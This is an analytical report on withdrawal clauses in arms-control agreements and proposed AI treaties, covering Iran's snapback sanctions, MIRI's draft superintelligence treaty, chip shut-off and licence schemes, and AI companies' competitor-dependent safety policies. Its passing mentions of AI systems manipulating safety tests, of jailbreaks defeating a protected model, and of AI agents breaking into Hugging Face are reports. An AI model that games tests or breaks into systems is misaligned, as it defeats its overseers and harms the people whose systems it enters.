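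But Iran did not return to compliance, before the deadline or afterwards. American sanctions had already deprived it of most of the trade promised under the deal, so UN sanctions were a weaker threat than in 2015. The Europeans also had to use snapback before it expired in the autumn, so they triggered it only two months after Israel and the United States had bombed Iran's nuclear sites, when Iran was least willing to admit inspectors.

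### Russia and China refuse to recognise the result

The day after the European notification, Russia's *Foreign Ministry statement on the United Kingdom, Germany, and France's unlawful actions* (2025) denied that the letter was a valid notification. Iran, Russia and China have made two main objections.

One objection is that the Europeans had not properly gone through the dispute procedure. The Europeans point to their complaint of January 2020, which the commission's coordinator acknowledged in writing, and to several later meetings, including one of ministers. Their case is weaker because the first stage was extended indefinitely and never formally ended. But the resolution only encourages participants to use the deal's procedures, and the 30 days start as soon as a participant state notifies the Council of what it believes to be significant non-performance.

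The other objection is that the Europeans had lost the right through their own breaches. They claimed to have kept their commitments throughout, but this was not quite true, because the EU kept its remaining proliferation sanctions when it was due to lift them in October 2023, citing Iran's conduct. Iran also argues that its reductions were a lawful remedy for the American exit, so the Europeans could not respond with a remedy of their own. It calls this "remedy against remedy".

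This is Iran's best argument, since the United States broke the deal first. But if it were right, Iran could have enriched any amount of uranium after 2018 without triggering snapback. The resolution also does not require a complainant to have kept its own commitments. Under the resolution's text, the sanctions are probably back in force, and the UN Secretariat has acted on that basis by proposing experts to monitor them.

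The sanctions freeze Iranian assets abroad, ban arms deals and penalise work on ballistic missiles, according to Siasat's *Russia, China veto UN bid to monitor Iran sanctions* (2026). Snapback restored these sanctions, along with a Security Council committee to oversee them. By September 2026, the committee still lacked a chair and a panel of experts acceptable to the Council's members. China and Russia had rejected eight candidates that April, diplomats told The National in *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring of Iran* (2026).

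On 17 September 2026 the two countries vetoed an American draft to renew the panel's mandate for a year, although eleven members supported it. The procedure had removed their veto over the sanctions, but monitoring required a new vote, which they could block. Britain said that the sanctions themselves remained binding on every UN member. Two weeks later the United States said it would pursue a separate multinational panel, according to The National's *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions* (2026). The United States also alleged that Russia had sent Iran fighter aircraft and armoured vehicles in late 2025. The arms embargo would forbid such a transfer, but Russia does not accept that the embargo is in force.

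Iran repeated in a letter of 2 December 2026 that Resolution 2231 had expired on 18 October 2025 and that every measure under it had ended, according to Tehran Times' *Iran rejects UN Sec. Gen.'s report on expired resolution 2231*. In the Western reading, snapback cancelled that expiry date, and the restored sanctions will last until the Council votes to end them.

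## A draft superintelligence treaty that requires disarming before leaving

In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, published a draft AI treaty. Before leaving it, a state would have to give up or disable nearly all the hardware it could use to develop advanced AI. After the state left, the remaining parties could still use force to stop it from starting again. By contrast, when the United States left the ABM and INF treaties, it kept everything it had built and was free to build more.

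MIRI wants to prevent anyone from building artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI that would greatly exceed human ability across most intellectual tasks, until it can be done safely. It believes that ASI built with anything like present methods would probably cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) contains the full draft treaty, with notes on the reasons and precedents for each article. The website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, has a version with almost the same exit terms. Its *Article XV* puts a body called the ISIA in charge of a state's departure, instead of the paper's Coalition Technical Body and Executive Council.

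### The limits behind the exit clause

The draft caps the computing power anyone may use to train an AI system at 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of training. By the paper's estimate, DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, took three times as many. American and Chinese inspectors would have to approve training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP.

Any chip cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 AI chips would have to be in a declared and monitored facility, where its owners could keep running existing AI models. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect some university laboratories as well as AI companies. States outside the treaty would normally be unable to buy AI chips or the machines that make them. The Executive Council, which at first would consist only of the United States and China, would decide by consensus.

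A party that kept its data centres after leaving could quickly exceed the cap. MIRI calculates that 16 H100s would need about two years to reach it. On the same assumptions, 100,000 H100s would reach it in about three hours and could finish a run a hundred times larger in under two weeks. Nobody knows how large a run would produce ASI, but inspectors who had to leave such a data centre would have little time to warn others. MIRI considers departing states an especially large risk because it expects the treaty's members to hold most of the world's AI hardware.

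### Article XV clause by clause

The treaty would have unlimited duration, on the model of the Chemical Weapons Convention. The halt is meant to end eventually, perhaps after researchers have spent years successfully solving problems in AI alignment, the work of making AI systems reliably do what people intend. But the draft has no expiry date or test for lifting the restrictions, so ending them would require an amendment, which needs the consensus of the Executive Council. A government that thought the danger had passed would have to persuade both the United States and China, or withdraw.

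A departing state would invoke the usual supreme-interests clause and notify the Coalition Technical Body. Unlike the NPT, the draft does not require the state to describe the extraordinary events behind its decision or to inform the Security Council. The paper gives no reason for this omission, but it matters less than it would in the NPT because the state would have to give up its hardware whatever its reasons for leaving.

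The draft treaty requires twelve months' notice, as the Outer Space Treaty does, rather than the 90 days in the Chemical Weapons Convention. The longer period is meant to leave time for disarmament. Some other AI proposals call for a much shorter one.

During those twelve months the state would have to help the Coalition Technical Body and the members of the Executive Council certify that it could not train or deploy dangerous AI after leaving. In particular, it would have to send its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment abroad, to a place the council approved, or permanently disable them. According to the MIRI paper, these duties go beyond any readily found in earlier withdrawal clauses. The closest parallel is the proposal that a state leaving the NPT should return the nuclear equipment it had imported as a party. The MIRI draft would also cover equipment a state had made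 itself.

A particular concern in the paper is that a country could join the treaty, build up a chip industry and then leave. Chips wear out or become obsolete within a few years, but factories can keep producing them for much longer. Under Article VI, the council would therefore have to consider the risk of withdrawal before letting a party buy chipmaking equipment. It could also limit how many AI chips the parties made each year, so that none could stockpile them for a quick breakout.

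The draft requires a departing state to disarm during the notice period but has no provision making the withdrawal invalid if the state refuses. Read literally, that state would still leave the treaty after twelve months, though it would be in breach of its duties and exposed to the treaty's enforcement measures. The draft also does not remove the United States or China from the Executive Council during its own withdrawal, so either could veto every proposed destination for its chips, although it would then have to disable them at home.

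Certifying that a state was "unable" to develop dangerous AI would also be hard. The state would keep its engineers, their knowledge and any clusters too small for the treaty to cover. Without large clusters it could do much less, but the paper warns that better algorithms steadily reduce the computing that a given capability requires.

### Protective actions after leaving

The last paragraph of Article XV keeps a departed state subject to Article XII. That article lets any party take "Protective Actions" if there is credible evidence that a state or other group is trying to build ASI, or is about to. The target need not be a party to the treaty. These actions include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military strikes on AI hardware.

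Except in emergencies, a party would have to try other means first, such as sanctions or an appeal to the Security Council. Any action would have to be necessary and proportionate. The party would publish its targets and the conditions under which it would stop. It could not use the action as a pretext for taking territory or changing a government. The Executive Council would review each action. In the book's version, but not the paper's, *Article XII* also requires the council to report to a conference of all the parties.

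Under the draft's definitions, the parties would presume that any unauthorised training run above the limits was an attempt to build superintelligence. A state that left the treaty and trained a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 could therefore face protective actions even if it only wanted a commercial chatbot. A military strike would probably be disproportionate, but sabotage or seizure of the state's chips might not be.

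The paper cites the UN sanctions on North Korea as a precedent for pursuing a state after it has left a treaty, while acknowledging that they did not stop the country's nuclear programme. Its precedents for protective actions in general are the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's centrifuges, the bombing of Iraq in 1998 and the strikes on Iran in June 2025. These attacks show that governments will sometimes attack a weapons programme, but no treaty clause authorised them. The sanctions on North Korea are different because the Security Council imposed them under its own powers in the UN Charter.

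### Stronger barriers to leaving

Scher and colleagues call the deterrents in their draft minimal and mention three ways to make withdrawal harder. Each would let other states cut off a departing state's chips instead of relying on it to surrender them.

Under one option, the United States and China would install shut-off switches in each other's chip clusters. If China left the treaty, the United States could permanently disable China's clusters, including those running permitted services for hospitals and businesses. But either government could also use the switches during a trade dispute or at the start of a war, and an outsider who broke into the system might be able to use them too. The threat of retaliation would discourage a deliberate shutdown if both countries depended on their clusters to a similar degree.

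Secure controls built into chips are not ready. In a 2024 report for the Center for a New American Security, Onni Aarne and two colleagues estimated that developing them would take two to five years. Scher and colleagues use that estimate and say they know of no significant progress since. Equipping chips with the controls would then take more time. Aarne's team thought producing new chips with them might take about four years, while Scher and colleagues hope to retrofit existing chips in one to two years if authorities are already tracking those chips.

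Those development estimates assume a state that tampers with its chips secretly and fears being caught. A state that is openly leaving could disconnect its clusters from outside signals and assign its best engineers to defeat the switches. Controls good enough to discourage secret tampering might not withstand that, so the estimates are probably too optimistic for controls meant to act as a barrier to exit.

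Another option is a licence that several parties must keep renewing. Manufacturers would build a lock into every new AI chip that stopped it working unless those parties renewed its licence. If licences lasted thirty days, a departing state's chips would shut down within a month of the others refusing renewal. The lock would be harder to defeat than a shut-off switch, because a state that blocked outside signals would also block its own renewals.

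The lock would affect only chips made under the scheme, so older ones would keep working until they wore out. It would be only as strong as the controls inside the chip, which face the same delays as the switches. China has an emerging chip industry and might make chips without locks if inspectors lost access to its factories. Any party able to refuse a renewal could demand concessions unrelated to AI. Requiring approval from, say, three of five parties would prevent any one government from shutting down another's chips, but a departing state with two or three friends could then keep its chips running.

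The parties could instead put important clusters in third countries. If the United States left the treaty, the host country could seize or destroy the American clusters on its territory. The United States would still have working computers at home, but it would lose the large clusters it had been using remotely. This option needs no new chip technology, since companies already rent computing power in distant data centres. But it would require a great deal of construction and electricity, and armed forces would be reluctant to send sensitive work abroad.

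The host would gain considerable power over the owners. It might seize the chips for its own use, give in to pressure from a rival, or leave the treaty. Article XV would require a departing host to give up the clusters on its territory, but the host would have physical control of them while it decided whether to comply.

According to the paper, stronger methods could become available with "a little technological investment". That may be true of third-country hosting, but it does not fit the paper's own estimate for secure controls on chips. The draft already includes a weaker version of the shut-off switch. Article VII allows the Coalition Technical Body to use remote deactivation as a verification method, so that the Executive Council can disable chips when it cannot verify compliance. Because the council decides by consensus, the United States and China could each block the deactivation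 of their own chips, which they could not do under a mutual shut-off switch.

### Whether this is still a right to leave

A state could formally leave the treaty under Article XV, and no other party could veto its decision. But it would gain very little. It would no longer have to admit inspectors, though it would have few large clusters left to inspect. It could not easily buy new chips, and it would risk attack if it trained a large model. According to the paper, all the parties would regard a departing state as having given up its right to AI infrastructure.

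The clause would be least useful to a party whose rival cheats. If the United States discovered China secretly training models far above the cap, then to leave under the MIRI draft it would have to spend the next year surrendering its own chips while China kept training. Under the INF Treaty, the United States could respond to Russia's violation by leaving and building the same kind of missile.

The draft offers the United States other remedies, but most of them depend on China's cooperation. The dispute procedure would let the two governments exchange explanations within days. A challenge inspection, which is a short-notice visit to a suspected site, would need the Executive Council's consensus, so China could block one on its own territory. The United States could act alone under Article XII, but that might mean attacking the data centres of a country with nuclear weapons.

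If China materially breached the treaty, the United States would probably suspend it rather than withdraw under Article XV, which requires a state to disarm before leaving. The draft has no suspension clause, but the general law of treaties could justify suspension in response to the breach, and the United States could then keep its chips. A government that wanted to escape the limits for a bad reason could also try to suspend the treaty by accusing a rival of cheating. If the accusation were false, the suspension would be unlawful, but the government would still have its hardware, whereas a state that followed Article XV honestly would have disarmed.

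MIRI's main defence is that ASI built anywhere would endanger everyone, including the country that built it, and that a government therefore loses nothing of value by giving up the freedom to leave and build it. This position is consistent and would justify very strict terms if the danger is as great as MIRI believes. But governments want exit clauses partly because their views may change. A state might sign the treaty because it fears ASI, then later receive good evidence that ASI could be built safely. It would still need American and Chinese consent to act on that evidence.

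A member of the drafting team has admitted that the team has no particular expertise in withdrawal terms. The member expressed little confidence in the draft's terms and expected governments to negotiate them heavily.

### Whether a great power would sign

A great power might refuse to sign such a treaty because it would have to let others oversee its disarmament if it later decided to leave. In 1946 the United States offered to give up its atomic weapons once an international authority controlled atomic energy, but the Soviet Union rejected the plan, which would have denied it a veto over punishments.

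The MIRI team replies that governments would sign only if they already took the danger of ASI very seriously. They could then join and get supervised access to AI chips, or stay out, lose that access and perhaps face sabotage. This choice could persuade a country that imports its chips to join, but it is much less persuasive for the United States, whose companies design most of the world's AI chips, or for China, which is developing its own.

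MIRI also compares the agreement to a wartime coalition. Winston Churchill had opposed communism all his life but supported the Soviet Union when Germany invaded it in 1941, and the Chinese Communists and the Kuomintang interrupted their civil war to fight Japan. MIRI accepts that critics could deny that ASI is a clear, external or defeatable enemy, but it expects the danger to become clearer. The comparison fits the exit terms less well, because Britain and the Soviet Union kept their own armies and neither had to disarm before leaving the alliance.

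In its May 2026 *Summary*, MIRI responds to doubts about political will by saying that such will often seems absent until a crisis or a surge of public support creates it. MIRI also describes a gradual path in which the United States and China would begin with joint commitments and limited information sharing. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that neither government was worried enough in mid-2025 to agree to a halt.

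The two governments might find the written terms easier to accept than they first appear, because each would have a veto on the Executive Council and only the other could realistically enforce Article XV against it. Smaller states would have no veto and would be fully subject to the exit terms. Shut-off switches or shared licences would make the terms more equal by making them effective against the great powers too, but would also make those powers less likely to sign.

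### Whether a treaty can license force against a former party

The UN Charter prohibits states from using force against each other, except in self-defence or when the Security Council authorises it. Article XII cites the self-defence exception, in Article 51 of the Charter, on the grounds that the scale and speed of the threat from ASI may require states to act pre-emptively.

This is a difficult argument under existing law. Article 51 refers to a state's right to defend itself "if an armed attack occurs". Many governments and lawyers accept that a state may also act against an imminent attack, though others disagree. Training an AI system is not an armed attack, and the people training it may not intend to harm anyone. Few governments would wait to settle the legal question if ASI were about to kill everyone, but Article XII would allow action much earlier, against a project whose danger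 other governments might dispute in good faith.

The treaty could not solve this problem by declaring such force lawful, because a state's obligations under the UN Charter prevail over those under any other treaty. The treaty also would not bind a state that never joined.

A former party's case differs slightly because it accepted Article XV when it joined. The Vienna Convention lets a treaty keep some obligations in force after a state leaves, so the remaining parties could argue that the state agreed in advance to remain subject to protective actions. That argument might support sanctions or the seizure of chips the state had promised to surrender. It is a weak basis for bombing a country whose current government objects, since the Charter's ban on force would still apply.

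The remaining parties could still bind one another to share intelligence, join in sanctions and not retaliate against a member that took protective action, as Article XII provides. That would leave a departing state more isolated, though it and its allies outside the treaty could fight back. The Security Council could also lawfully authorise force, but the United States or China could veto the resolution if it were the departing state.

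The paper concedes that a treaty might leave the threat of force unstated, as similar agreements often do. It argues for stating the threat on the grounds that a clear threat deters better and a written clause can limit when and how states use force. The limits it proposes are sensible, but the acting state would judge the evidence for itself, and the review might come only after the strike. If the Executive Council's consensus rule applied to these reviews, the United States or China could block a finding that its own strike had been unjustified. A government looking for a reason to attack a rival's data centres could therefore exaggerate the danger of the AI being trained there, with little risk that the council would condemn the attack.

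## Other AI proposals: fixed terms, short notice and trade pressure

MIRI's draft treaty would give a departing state twelve months to surrender its AI hardware. Finke, a researcher at ETH Zürich, proposes much looser terms in a 2026 workshop paper. His agreement would run for five years, and a party could leave early on four months' notice and keep its data centres. Other proposals rely more on trade pressure or on agreed warning signs.

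### Loosening the limits and leaving early

Like MIRI, Finke assumes a cap on the computing power used to train an AI system. The parties would be China and the members of NATO. Some states outside the agreement could still develop advanced AI, though they would start well behind. No party could switch off another's chips, so a great power would comply mainly to protect its reputation.

The limits could end because the parties agree that advanced AI has become safe enough, or because a party leaves before it has. Finke wants an agreement that encourages a safe ending and discourages early departure. None of the arms control and environmental treaties he surveyed sets conditions for ending the whole treaty once it has served its purpose. They deal mainly with a party that wants to leave before then.

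With a compute cap, the parties can loosen the limit in steps by raising the number, and a high enough cap amounts to ending the agreement. Finke judges possible conditions for raising it by four criteria:

- **Accuracy:** whether the condition is met only when the danger has really fallen, even if AI companies work hard to satisfy its wording.
- **Verifiability:** whether all the parties can tell that it has been met.
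- **Preservation of sovereignty:** whether a state that changes its mind about AI still has a plausible way out.
- **Precedent:** whether similar conditions have worked in earlier treaties.

He ranks accuracy first, followed by sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. This ranking assumes that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s. His marks for five of the conditions he considers are:

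| Condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A single global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |

"Extraordinary events" gets low marks as a test of whether advanced AI has become safe, but drafters write supreme-interests clauses to let states leave while the danger remains. A party leaves under such a clause because it believes its own interests are in danger, and its departure gives the others no evidence that AI has become safe. The clause is also self-judging, and Finke notes that governments have disagreed about whether such withdrawals were legitimate. It can still belong in the agreement despite being a poor test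 of safety, and Finke includes one in his.

Finke gives his only high mark for accuracy to progress in preparedness, which covers both safety research and society's readiness for advanced AI, but such a condition is hard to write. He cites an experiment in which testers spent about 3,000 hours trying to get harmful answers from a protected AI system in ten test cases. None of them succeeded in all ten, but when the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days. A condition based on the absence of AI incidents would be easier to check, but anyone who wanted to keep the limits could cause incidents deliberately. An absence of incidents with today's systems would also be weak evidence about the safety of stronger ones.

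### A fixed term

Finke would postpone writing a test of safety, since nobody can yet write a good one. The parties would adopt the cap immediately and set up an organisation to propose conditions for raising it. Those conditions would have to address rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic effects on society. If the parties had not agreed on them after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end.

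Finke takes this two-stage design from the 1985 Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer, which committed states mainly to research. Binding limits followed two years later in the Montreal Protocol. Finke wants the limits to come first because AI changes much faster than the ozone layer did. A deadlock would also do more harm under his design, because it would remove limits already in effect, while failed ozone talks would have left states carrying on as before.

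A government that dislikes the agreement can wait for it to expire, whereas to use a withdrawal clause it might have to claim that its supreme interests are in danger or accuse a rival of cheating. With a five-year term, it would never have to wait very long, so it would have less reason to invent a pretext.

But expiry frees every party at once, including those that want to continue. If an extension needed everyone's consent, the United States or China could end the limits for all by refusing, whereas under MIRI's draft either could keep the limits in force indefinitely by refusing to lift them. Finke suggests that consent from a designated group of parties might be enough to move to the next phase, but that group would almost certainly include both countries.

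The NPT instead provided for a conference after 25 years to decide by majority vote how long the treaty should continue, and in 1995 the parties extended it indefinitely. No single state could end the treaty by withholding its consent. Under a similar rule, a majority could not realistically hold the United States or China to an AI cap for long against its will, but a government that wanted to leave would at least have to do so openly.

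A known end date also lets companies prepare. Finke warns that if AI developers expected the agreement to lapse, they could prepare for a rapid expansion, for example by stockpiling chips to use the day after expiry. The cap would not stop algorithms from improving in the meantime, so the first large training runs after five years could produce much more capable systems than any before them. The end of New START was less abrupt, because adding warheads to missiles takes months or years.

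### The case for four months' notice

Finke bases his notice period on a scenario in which a non-party that was well behind acquires enough chips for a training run at the agreement's cap and starts building a data centre to house them. Once the centre opens, the non-party will be roughly level with the leading parties. Finke thinks the parties should have enough time to stay ahead, so a party that gives notice when construction begins should be free of the cap by the time the centre opens.

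Finke takes the construction times from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development. The fastest plan for a gigawatt-scale frontier AI data centre allowed 12 months, but builders had completed one frontier facility in about four. Because the parties must be ready for the fastest plausible rival, Finke recommends four months' notice, which is shorter than most notice periods in a survey of 86 international agreements. Under MIRI's twelve-month rule, a party could remain bound for eight months after the outsider's data centre opened.

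The calculation assumes that a party notices the construction at once. If American intelligence took two months to identify the site and the government took another month to decide, the United States would still be bound for three months after the centre opened. It could still keep its lead, because the outsider would have to train its model, which might take weeks or months, and the United States would probably have better algorithms.

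A more serious problem is that a rival may not need to build anything, in which case construction time gives no warning. Finke expects the use of existing AI models to remain largely unrestricted, so many large data centres would be running them. The owners could switch these centres to a forbidden training run almost immediately. This applies both to non-parties that had built such centres for ordinary commercial services and to the parties themselves, which would have most of the world's large data centres. Breakout time in these cases could be days or weeks, which is shorter than any practical notice period.

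If the rival is a party that cheats, the other parties could probably suspend the agreement for material breach instead of withdrawing. They could not do this if the rival never joined, so the notice period matters most in that case.

The right notice period also depends on the size of the cap. Finke assumes a training run at the limit would need a large modern data centre. MIRI's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP is far lower. By MIRI's figures, about 1,000 Nvidia H100 chips could reach it in roughly twelve days. The chips would cost about $30 million and fit into many existing data centres. Finke acknowledges that construction times could be shorter if the agreement restricted smaller facilities. With a cap as low as MIRI's, four months would be too long for his purpose.

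The faster AI advances, the more a party could lose while it waits. Finke cites an Epoch AI analysis, based on Epoch's index of AI capabilities, that found Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023. If the leader stopped advancing and a follower seven months behind kept its pace, the follower would close more than half of the gap in four months and be five months ahead after twelve.

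This comparison exaggerates the danger somewhat. The leader's algorithms would keep improving under the cap. Finke also assumes that China has joined, and his outsider would start further behind than China. A follower may also slow down once it has nobody to copy. Even so, a leading state could probably accept a four-month delay much more easily than a year's.

A short notice period also has a drawback for the parties that stay. If the United States gave notice, it could exceed the cap with its existing data centres four months later. China would have strong reason to give notice within days, and the agreement between the two main powers could collapse almost as soon as the American withdrawal took effect. Four months would still leave some time for diplomacy. The United States and North Korea reached an understanding within three months in 1993, and the naval powers agreed on a new battleship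 limit in about the same time in 1938.

### Whether the agreement needs an exit clause

Finke includes a withdrawal clause largely because a non-party might catch up, and he would leave it out if no such state existed. He cites the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty and the disputes over withdrawals from the ABM Treaty and the NPT.

The Washington treaty had an exit clause, which Japan used, but no party could leave before the end of 1936. Its example supports a guaranteed minimum term, but not a treaty that a state can never leave. Finke's five-year agreement would have a guaranteed minimum term if the drafters removed early withdrawal.

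Outsiders' chances of catching up depend partly on who controls the hardware. MIRI argues that an agreement can work without every country joining, because a coalition that controls advanced chips, chip factories and access to cloud computing can detect and deter dangerous projects elsewhere. If MIRI is right, the outsider Finke describes would be unable to get the chips it needs.

Recent American experience suggests that such control is difficult. In November 2026 the United States restricted the remote use of its advanced chips after Chinese companies found ways around its export controls. According to GZERO Media's *The Trump-Xi summit can't escape the fallout of Nvidia's spygate*, the new rule covers overseas data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. It also requires licences for chip exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil,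 because buyers there might divert the chips. A coalition that included China would find control easier, because China would help enforce it, but a government deciding whether to give up its right to leave would still be unwise to assume that no chips could be diverted.

If the parties omitted the clause and an outsider caught up, they might try to invoke a fundamental change of circumstances. Finke thinks this is one of the likelier situations where that rule could apply. He is probably too optimistic, because the rule excludes changes that the parties foresaw, and people are already discussing this one. A cap on training would also require the same restraint after an outsider caught up as before.

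Omitting the clause also conflicts with Finke's concern for sovereignty. He warns that a state with too little freedom under the agreement becomes more likely to violate it, especially when nobody can switch off its chips. A fixed five-year term would reduce that danger, but a government that thought a rival was about to overtake it might not wait for the term to end.

### A six-month exit in the 2023 draft

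*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (Miotti, 2023) sets out a draft treaty with the same cap MIRI later chose, 10²⁴ FLOP. The treaty would also ban human-level AI and superintelligence, however little computing power they needed. It would have no fixed term. A future international agency could lift the cap if it had compelling evidence that it could build and deploy such systems safely.

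A party could withdraw under the usual supreme-interests clause by giving six months' notice and stating the events behind its decision. It could keep all its hardware. Every party would have to report its large concentrations of advanced hardware, so the others would at least know where the withdrawing party's declared chips were until the six months ended.

The draft has no suspension clause and sets no penalty for a breach. A party that suspected a rival of cheating could report it to the UN Security Council and raise the matter on an international hotline. If the two disagreed about what the treaty required, they would have to consult and seek a peaceful settlement. If the rival kept training, the complainant would have to either rely on the general law of treaties or give notice of withdrawal and remain bound for six more months.

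The treaty would take effect 60 days after a second state ratified it. Its first parties could therefore face many states outside the treaty with powerful AI industries, but could not exceed the cap in response without withdrawing. This might discourage the United States or China from ratifying before the other did.

### Trade pressure on a rival

Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argue that China will not accept a deal to slow AI development if it would remain in second place permanently. They therefore want the United States to be ready to threaten "throttling" to bring China into a mutual deal.

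Japan left the Washington treaty over its unequal ratios, which supports their view of how a weaker power might react. A compute cap would be the same for everyone, so China might resent it less. But the United States would keep any lead it already had in chips and algorithms.

China's supply of American chips is the most obvious thing for Washington to restrict. The United States could loosen export controls when China joined an agreement and tighten them again if China stopped complying. Both countries would remain in the agreement during the dispute, and Washington could easily undo the tighter controls. But these controls would not stop China from using chips it already had, so they would work better against a slow build-up than against a sudden breakout.

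Such pressure is also slow and hard to separate from other disputes. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spent months pushing for action on chips while President Trump avoided confronting China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China* (2026). The administration issued the new rule only hours before Bessent and Trump left for Asia. GZERO Media adds that China retaliated effectively against Trump's trade war in 2025 and that Trump backed down. A threat the United States had already abandoned once might not persuade China to limit its AI companies.

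China would also want some assurance that the United States would tighten the controls only in disputes about AI. If the United States cut off China's chip supply over Taiwan or tariffs, China could lose interest in an AI agreement, much as Iran lost interest in the 2015 nuclear deal after American sanctions returned.

### Shared warning signs and brakes

Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, proposes that the United States and China leave AI development mostly free but agree in advance on warning signs. If these showed that a dangerous capability was approaching faster than safeguards could keep up, specified development work would slow or pause. Possible signs include AI doing more AI research by itself, more sophisticated attempts to manipulate safety tests and unusual growth in computing power.

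Wagman's pact would impose obligations after an event, whereas most of the arms control clauses free a party from them. Governments might find such a pact easier to sign because they would give up little at first. But the obligations would take effect just as an important new capability came within reach, when a government would be most tempted to ignore or dispute the warning. The two governments would also have to decide whether a warning in an American laboratory obliged Chinese companies to pause too. If it did not, the pause would give China time to catch up.

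Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible and wants cheating to be detectable and costly enough to make compliance worthwhile. In an earlier article, *The Pope and Anthropic agree* (Wagman, 2026), she took international standards against money laundering as her model. The Financial Action Task Force, whose risk group she once chaired, sets those standards and reviews whether countries follow them. For AI, she suggested a system backed by a broad coalition such as the G20, in which compliance would bring market access and non-compliance would carry rising costs. That article does not mention withdrawal.

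Her model has worked best against countries that depend on foreign banks and markets. The task force has kept North Korea and Iran on its blacklist for years, but a coalition would find it much harder to shut the United States or China out of world trade. Raising a rival's costs would also do little to help a state that had paused while the rival kept going. Before agreeing to the brakes, both governments would want to know how much evidence of the other's cheating would entitle them to resume.

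## AI companies' safety policies that loosen when competitors do not comply

Two AI companies already have safety policies that depend on what their rivals do. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, may lower its safeguards if another developer builds a dangerous system without comparable ones. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, promises to delay its most powerful models only in certain competitive situations, such as when it has a significant lead.

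Each company wrote its own policy and judges whether the policy's conditions are met. The policies are voluntary, as is the accord that both companies signed at the White House in September 2026, so a company that changes its mind has no binding commitment to withdraw from. It can rewrite its policy without its rivals' consent.

### OpenAI's conditions for lowering safeguards

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. In each area a model can reach a High or a Critical threshold. For example, a model is High if it can give a novice meaningful help in making a known biological weapon, and Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected computer systems without human help. OpenAI promises not to release a High model until its safeguards, such as refusing dangerous requests and monitoring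 users, sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm. A Critical model also needs such safeguards during development.

The competitor clause applies if another company develops or releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then lower its own requirements in the same area, on these conditions:

- It rigorously confirms that the other company has done this.
- It judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
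- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other company's and shares information to support that claim.

OpenAI's clause resembles the escalator clauses of the interwar naval treaties, because the company can relax one requirement, openly and up to a limit, while the rest of the policy stands. The weakest condition is the one about overall risk, since a careless rival has already raised that risk and any further increase from OpenAI looks small by comparison. The clause also covers systems that a rival has developed but not released, which outsiders can rarely examine. OpenAI's announcement, *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, mentioned only releases. Fortune (2025) reported that critics singled out the clause when it appeared.

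A rival's conduct can also affect OpenAI's decisions even if OpenAI does not invoke the clause. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders, considers the risk that other companies' models already pose when it assesses whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. A rival's careless release could therefore make weaker safeguards seem sufficient, and OpenAI would not have to meet the clause's four conditions. The thresholds are more stable. For biological weapons, for example, OpenAI compares a model with the tools available in 2021, so a rival's new model does not change what counts as High.

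In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it was about to release. It had written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. Later in August, after its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI said it would rewrite its safety rules. It is unclear whether the rewrite changes the competitor clause, so only the April 2025 wording of the four conditions is firmly known.

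### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2026

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) committed to pausing training or delaying release whenever it could not meet the safety requirements for a more capable model. In a footnote, it added that it would measure a model's danger against a world without other advanced AI systems, to avoid a "race to the bottom". A catastrophic risk from other companies' models would therefore not make it acceptable for Anthropic's models to pose one.

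By May 2025, Anthropic's policy had a footnote saying the company might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent measures and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic reasoned that its own contribution to the risk would then be small. If it did so, it would have to acknowledge the overall danger, including from its own systems, and work hard to persuade the US government to regulate. Unlike OpenAI, it did not promise to keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. The main text still required a pause in training if Anthropic could not secure a dangerous model against theft.

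Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, took effect on 24 February 2026 and replaced this arrangement. It separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do, which it says it cannot commit to alone. An appendix then commits Anthropic to delay development and release in two situations:

- **Anthropic is ahead.** It has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It must delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
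- **Its competitors are careful.** It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong safety argument. It must delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

Suppose Anthropic has such a model and one rival, with poor safeguards, is two months behind. Anthropic's lead is too short for the first commitment to apply, and the rival's poor safeguards rule out the second. Anthropic may still choose to delay, but it has not promised to. Even when the first commitment applies, Anthropic need delay only as long as its lead lasts, even if researchers have not solved the safety problem by then.

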